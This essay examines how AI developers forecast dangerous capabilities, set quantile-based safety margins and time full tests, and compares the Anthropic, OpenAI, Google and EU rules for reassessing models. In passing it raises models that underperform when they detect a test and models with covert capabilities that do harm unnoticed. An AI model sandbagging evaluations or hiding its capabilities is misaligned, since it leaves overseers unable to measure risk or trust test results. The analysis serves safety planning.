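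The same experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained such skills. Nobody can yet tell how accurate those figures are. Even if the higher one is correct, there is an 86 percent chance of a decade without such an epidemic. As with forecasts of rare behaviour, there is much more evidence about how well people predict test results than about how well they predict harm.

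Epoch AI's June 2026 review, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found that a new model, Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If a developer had planned its safeguards around the trend, they would have been about seven months late for exploitation but might have been on time for discovery. A single forecast of "hacking ability" would have hidden this difference between exploiting flaws and finding them.

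Models are also approaching the maximum score on tests of exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Once models reach the maximum, a forecaster can no longer tell from the test whether the next model is on trend or ahead of it.

Some developers and evaluators forecast only that models will stay below a dangerous level, rather than predicting a score. After evaluating GPT-5, METR judged it very unlikely that further incremental development would reach the levels that concerned it, unless the trend broke dramatically. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR made a similar judgement covering the next six months.

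Such a forecast is useful for deciding on safeguards but hard to score. "Very unlikely" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent, and the forecast makes an exception for a break in the trend, which is when such forecasts usually fail. Before the six months were over, METR had added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. METR could have made the judgement easier to check by giving a probability that included the chance of a break.

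### Were forecasts mostly too low?

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

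Forecasters also underestimated progress on measures other than benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters on the panel that Todd joined expected an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

The largest error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because problems with known answers seemed a poor guide to new discoveries.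 Those problems turned out to be an informative comparison class in this case, even though they had looked too easy.

A different collection of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were overestimates: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

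Both collections can be accurate. Some people get attention for predicting dramatic change, while survey panels include many cautious people who answer because someone asked them. The forecasts also cover different outcomes, since panels mostly predicted scores and two of the Ledger's four misses were about jobs. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

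A developer's internal forecast of a test score looks more like the panel questions than like a public prediction about radiologists, so Todd's collection is the better comparison. It is still imperfect because a developer knows its own plans for compute and post-training, which the panel members did not. Selective publication also distorts the record of such internal forecasts the most.

### Should forecasters correct for past errors?

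If forecasts have mostly been too low, raising the next one by the average past error can count the same evidence twice, since the forecaster may already have adjusted for that error. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster trend that followed, because it was unclear which would last. By the end of 2025, Todd had switched to the faster trend, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

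A forecaster who started from a horizon of 5 hours in January 2026 and assumed a doubling every seven months would predict 16 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon actually doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.4. Switching to the four-month rate would correct this error. Multiplying the new forecast by that factor as well would correct it twice and give 98 hours.

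Past errors may also be a poor guide to the size of future ones. According to METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If progress keeps accelerating, even a forecast that extends the recent trend will again be too low. If it slows, a correction based on errors from 2025 and 2026 will make the forecast too high, as happened to those who expected an 8-hour horizon in August 2025.

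The record also contains far fewer independent cases than forecasts. Most misses since 2024 depend on the same question, whether the faster trend would last. If the errors of seven forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts count as about 1.2 independent cases after adjusting for clustering. Similarly, a thousand researchers who all misjudge mathematics in the same survey add little more than one independent case.

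There are two prominent published successes in forecasting from a developer's own smaller models. Krajewski's 12 benchmarks add roughly one more case, because they share the same training runs. Industry trends since 2024 have produced perhaps two or three separate surprises: the faster growth after reinforcement learning expanded, the further acceleration since late 2025, and possibly the breakthrough in mathematics. There are about three cases of forecasting dangerous capabilities, one for biology and two overlapping ones for hacking.

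All three of those dangerous capability forecasts were too low or at the late end. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three independent misses would still fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The pattern is a reason to suspect a bias, but three forecasts are too few to measure it.

Bühlmann's formula can give such a short record partial weight. Suppose a developer finds that its three independent forecasts of when a dangerous skill would appear were six months too late on average. If k is 3, the record gets a weight of one half, and the developer should make its next forecast three months earlier. It should first recalculate the old forecasts with its current method, because errors that this method would have avoided need no further correction.

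## How large a safety margin should a prediction carry?

A developer that has corrected its forecasts for past errors is still about as likely to guess too low as too high. This is a problem when one error is worse than the other. Guessing too high means paying for safeguards that a harmless model didn't need, while guessing too low can mean releasing a model that helps people break into computer networks. If guessing too low is much worse, the developer should take precautions even when its best estimate is below the danger threshold.

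### Acting on a higher percentile

Let p be the probability that the target model crosses the threshold. Let c_over be the cost of unnecessary precautions, and c_under the cost of missing a danger, beyond what the precautions would have cost. Without precautions, the expected cost is p · c_under. With them it is (1 − p) · c_over, because the developer wastes them only if the model turns out to be harmless. Precautions are cheaper on average when

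p · c_under > (1 − p) · c_over

which rearranges to

1 − p < c_under / (c_under + c_over)

The left side is the probability that the target stays below the threshold. The right side determines which *quantile* of the forecast to use, which is the score that the target will stay below with that probability. If this score is above the threshold, the developer should act as if the target will cross the threshold. If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the quantile is the median. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the quantile is the 90th percentile.

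In the invented example with three siblings, the forecast was −0.4 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.72 from the errors in the family's level, its slope and the target's own result. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the forecast's 90th percentile is 0.52 logits, or a 63 percent success rate. If the danger threshold is a 50 percent success rate, the developer should treat it as crossed, although the central estimate is only 40 percent.

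The target has about a 29 percent chance of exceeding 50 percent. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 9, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.29 × 9, or 2.6, and taking precautions has an expected loss of 0.71.

The developer doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. At a 29 percent chance, precautions are worthwhile whenever a missed danger is more than about 2.5 times as bad, so ratios of 5 to 1 and 50 to 1 lead to the same decision. It matters more whose losses the developer counts. A company bears the losses from its own delays, but other people would bear much of the harm from a cyberattack. If the ratio is 9 to 1 for society but only 2 to 1 for the company, the company will hold off on precautions that society would want it to take.

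Extreme ratios make the rule less reliable. At 999 to 1, the developer would use the 99.9th percentile, which is 86 percent in the example. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, and three siblings are too few to test that assumption so far from the centre.

### The reference class changes the margin too

The margin between the central estimate and the 90th percentile depends on the comparison models as well as on the costs. These are the earlier forecasts for the same target:

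| Basis of the forecast | Central estimate | Margin in logits | 90th percentile | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-family curve only | 27% | 1.07 | 52% | 12% |
| Curve and the siblings' average lead | 35% | 0.97 | 59% | 21% |
| Curve, the siblings' lead and its growth | 40% | 0.92 | 63% | 29% |
| The siblings' own trend line | 60% | 1.28 | 84% | 66% |

The all-family curve needs a wider margin than the two weighted forecasts because its margin has to cover all the differences between families. The siblings' own line needs the widest margin because it relies on only three results.

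If the threshold is 50 percent and missing a danger is nine times as bad as taking needless precautions, all four forecasts call for precautions. If the threshold is 60 percent, only the last two do. The choice of reference class also matters if missing a danger is only five times as bad. The developer should then act when the chance of danger exceeds one in six, and the all-family curve alone gives only 12 percent.

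None of these margins allows for a change that the comparison models never went through. The new post-training in the earlier example, which added 1.5 logits, would take the target well past the 63 percent that the developer prepared for. To cover it with a wider margin, the developer would have to use the 98th percentile, which makes sense only if missing a danger is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It would be less wasteful to notice that the target no longer resembles the comparison models and assess it again.

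### What current rules treat as comparable

Companies' safety policies and the European Union's code of practice mostly specify when a new model differs enough from one the developer has already assessed to need another assessment. They don't use quantiles.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted safety rules that developers of the most advanced models can sign.

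| Rules | Comparison model | What the developer compares | Margin | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Capability, or risk for internal models | "Significantly" more; no number | At public release of such a model, or within 30 days of identifying an internal one; general risk reports every 3–6 months |
| OpenAI | The model it was derived from, or earlier models whose safeguards already cover the risk | Origin, capability and conditions of use | Warning scores set in advance for each test; no general figure | Before any deployment with a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
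| Google | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment | Origin, size, types of input and output, general benchmarks | An alert threshold before the critical level; no general figure | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again after a material rise in capability |
| EU code | A model that already complies with the code | Benchmark scores, architecture and other characteristics | Scores must be comparable | Outside evaluation for each model, unless it is "similarly safe" |

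Anthropic and Google used to set numerical margins in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Tripling both the compute and the efficiency of the algorithms multiplies effective compute by nine. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer and scheduled full assessments after every fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. In its record of past changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough predictions,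 and warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The same multiple of compute also gives different margins of ability for different skills. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 logit to a test score, a sixfold increase adds 0.78 logits, which is less than the 0.92-logit margin in the example. If a tenfold increase adds 2 logits, a sixfold increase adds 1.56. A developer would need a separate multiple for each dangerous skill, and choosing those multiples would require the forecasts that Anthropic said it could not make with confidence.

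### The same compute with much stronger post-training

Suppose a new model has the same design and training compute as its predecessor, but new post-training raises its score on a hacking test by 1.5 logits. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 logit, matching that gain with compute alone would take about 32 times as much.

Anthropic's 2024 rule could have missed this model for months. The model's compute had not grown, so it would have met the fourfold test only if Anthropic had converted the post-training gain into effective compute. The other test measured months of improvement, but a developer can sometimes make a large gain in a few weeks. The current policy handles the case better because it applies wherever the extra capability came from. But Anthropic has to decide whether the model is "significantly more capable", and the policy doesn't give a number, so two careful people could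 disagree about a gain half as large as this one.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, so it would cover this one if OpenAI treated it as a new frontier model. Coverage is less clear if OpenAI treated it as a fine-tuned version of its predecessor. When a model is below the first danger threshold, called High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models derived from it, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for a smaller copy of an old model, but this model gained its new skill through fine-tuning. OpenAI would need a quick test or a forecast to know that the exception applied.

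OpenAI also begins work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold". If "likely" means more than 50 percent, this rule gives both kinds of error equal weight, and the developer in the example, with an estimate of 29 percent, would not start yet. In practice, OpenAI has acted on less than "likely". In August 2026 it applied its strictest security to its Astra model because the model "may" have reached the Critical level for hacking.

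Google would probably notice the model first, because it checks for changes in capability at the end of post-training runs. But scores on a general benchmark may barely change after training that mainly improves hacking, just as an average scaling curve can hide one fast-improving domain. Google may also run short versions of its dangerous capability tests then, but it doesn't commit to always doing so. Running them after every major change in post-training would fix most of this problem.

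Google may also lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up, or update it when a model sets off the alert but still seems far from the critical level. Some adjustment is sensible as evidence improves. But a developer that raises its threshold after each alarm can use up its safety margin without ever deciding to, which is a good reason to fix the cost ratio in advance.

Under the EU code, a developer must arrange an independent outside evaluation unless it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on comparable benchmark scores and similar characteristics, such as architecture. The new model has the same architecture as its predecessor, so only benchmarks that include hacking could reveal the difference. Developers usually have the information needed for this comparison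 only for their own models, so in practice those models make up most of the reference class.

A mistaken match could also be hard for outsiders to discover. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". One wrong comparison could therefore let a developer avoid both outside testing and publishing these summaries.

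Under these rules, other companies' models matter at a different stage, when developers assess added risk and choose safeguards. Google considers what publicly available models can already do when it judges how much risk a release would add. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk. A rival's dangerous model can therefore be a reason to relax precautions, even though it would also raise the forecast for the developer's own next model. Developers should make the capability forecast first and keep it separate from the argument about added risk.

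### When safety depends on limited capabilities

Capability forecasts matter most when a developer has little other evidence that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned behaviour is low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

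Outsiders can't fully check the first claim, because Anthropic may leave sensitive details, such as its training methods, out of the public version. Its policy automatically requires full outside review only when a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and also omits information a safety researcher would consider important.

The policy also allows a developer to base its case for safety largely on the limits of its models' capabilities while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case should rest instead on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the models' behaviour. It is hard to know when to switch. Good monitoring may still work on a somewhat stronger model, but an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe fails as soon as a model is strong enough. If the developer in the example relied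 on such an argument, and it stopped working at the 50 percent threshold, there would be a 29 percent chance that it didn't apply to the next model.

An underestimate is also more harmful when safeguards are weak. A developer with several strong defences might get through a wrong forecast without any harm, so it can use a lower quantile of the forecast. A developer that relies on its models being too limited to cause harm should use a higher quantile until it has other safeguards.

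### Using predictions to time full tests

One objection to wide margins is that they lead to expensive precautions for harmless models. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a developer acts when the chance of danger is just over 10 percent, and nearly nine in ten of those borderline alarms will be false. Even in the example, the alarm has a 71 percent chance of being false.

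The precautions can delay development and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI took these steps partly because of a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so they were not a response to a forecast alone. Three months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

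A false alarm may also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. If this is right, c_over includes some added danger as well as lost money, and the correct quantile is lower. It is hard to say how much lower, because that depends on what competitors would do.

The best reply is that an alarm doesn't have to lead straight to the most expensive precautions. The developer can use it to decide when to run a full test. Suppose that a full test costs a fifth as much as unnecessary precautions, misses one dangerous model in ten, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that the result arrives before any harm can occur. At a 29 percent chance of danger and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the expected costs are:

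| Decision | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.29 × 9 | 2.6 |
| Take full precautions now | 0.71 × 1 | 0.71 |
| Test first, then decide | 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.1 × 9 | 0.46 |

With these costs, testing first is cheapest when the chance of danger is between about 2.5 and 42 percent. Below that range, the developer can rely on the forecast, and above it, should start precautions at once. Three of the four forecasts for the invented target fall inside the range. The fourth, from the siblings' own trend line, is 66 percent, so the choice of reference class still affects the decision.

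The calculation also shows that if the test misses more than about one dangerous model in five, taking precautions immediately is better than testing first. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better methods keep appearing. A model that underperforms when it detects signs of a test would raise the miss rate further. A developer that doubts its tests should apply a safety margin to the test results as well as to the forecast.

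A developer may need to place temporary restrictions on a model before it has test results, because thieves could steal the model during training, some safeguards take months to build, and a model with strong hacking skills might attack systems outside the test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level and began monitoring all the model's tool use while it gathered more evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI therefore had the restrictions in place more than three weeks before it was sure it needed them, although one correct alarm can't show how often such alarms would be false.

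The developer can also use the forecast to schedule the first full test. With the costs in this example, the test should take place at the first checkpoint where the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 2.5 percent. If the developer waits until the central estimate reaches the threshold, the model already has an even chance of being dangerous.
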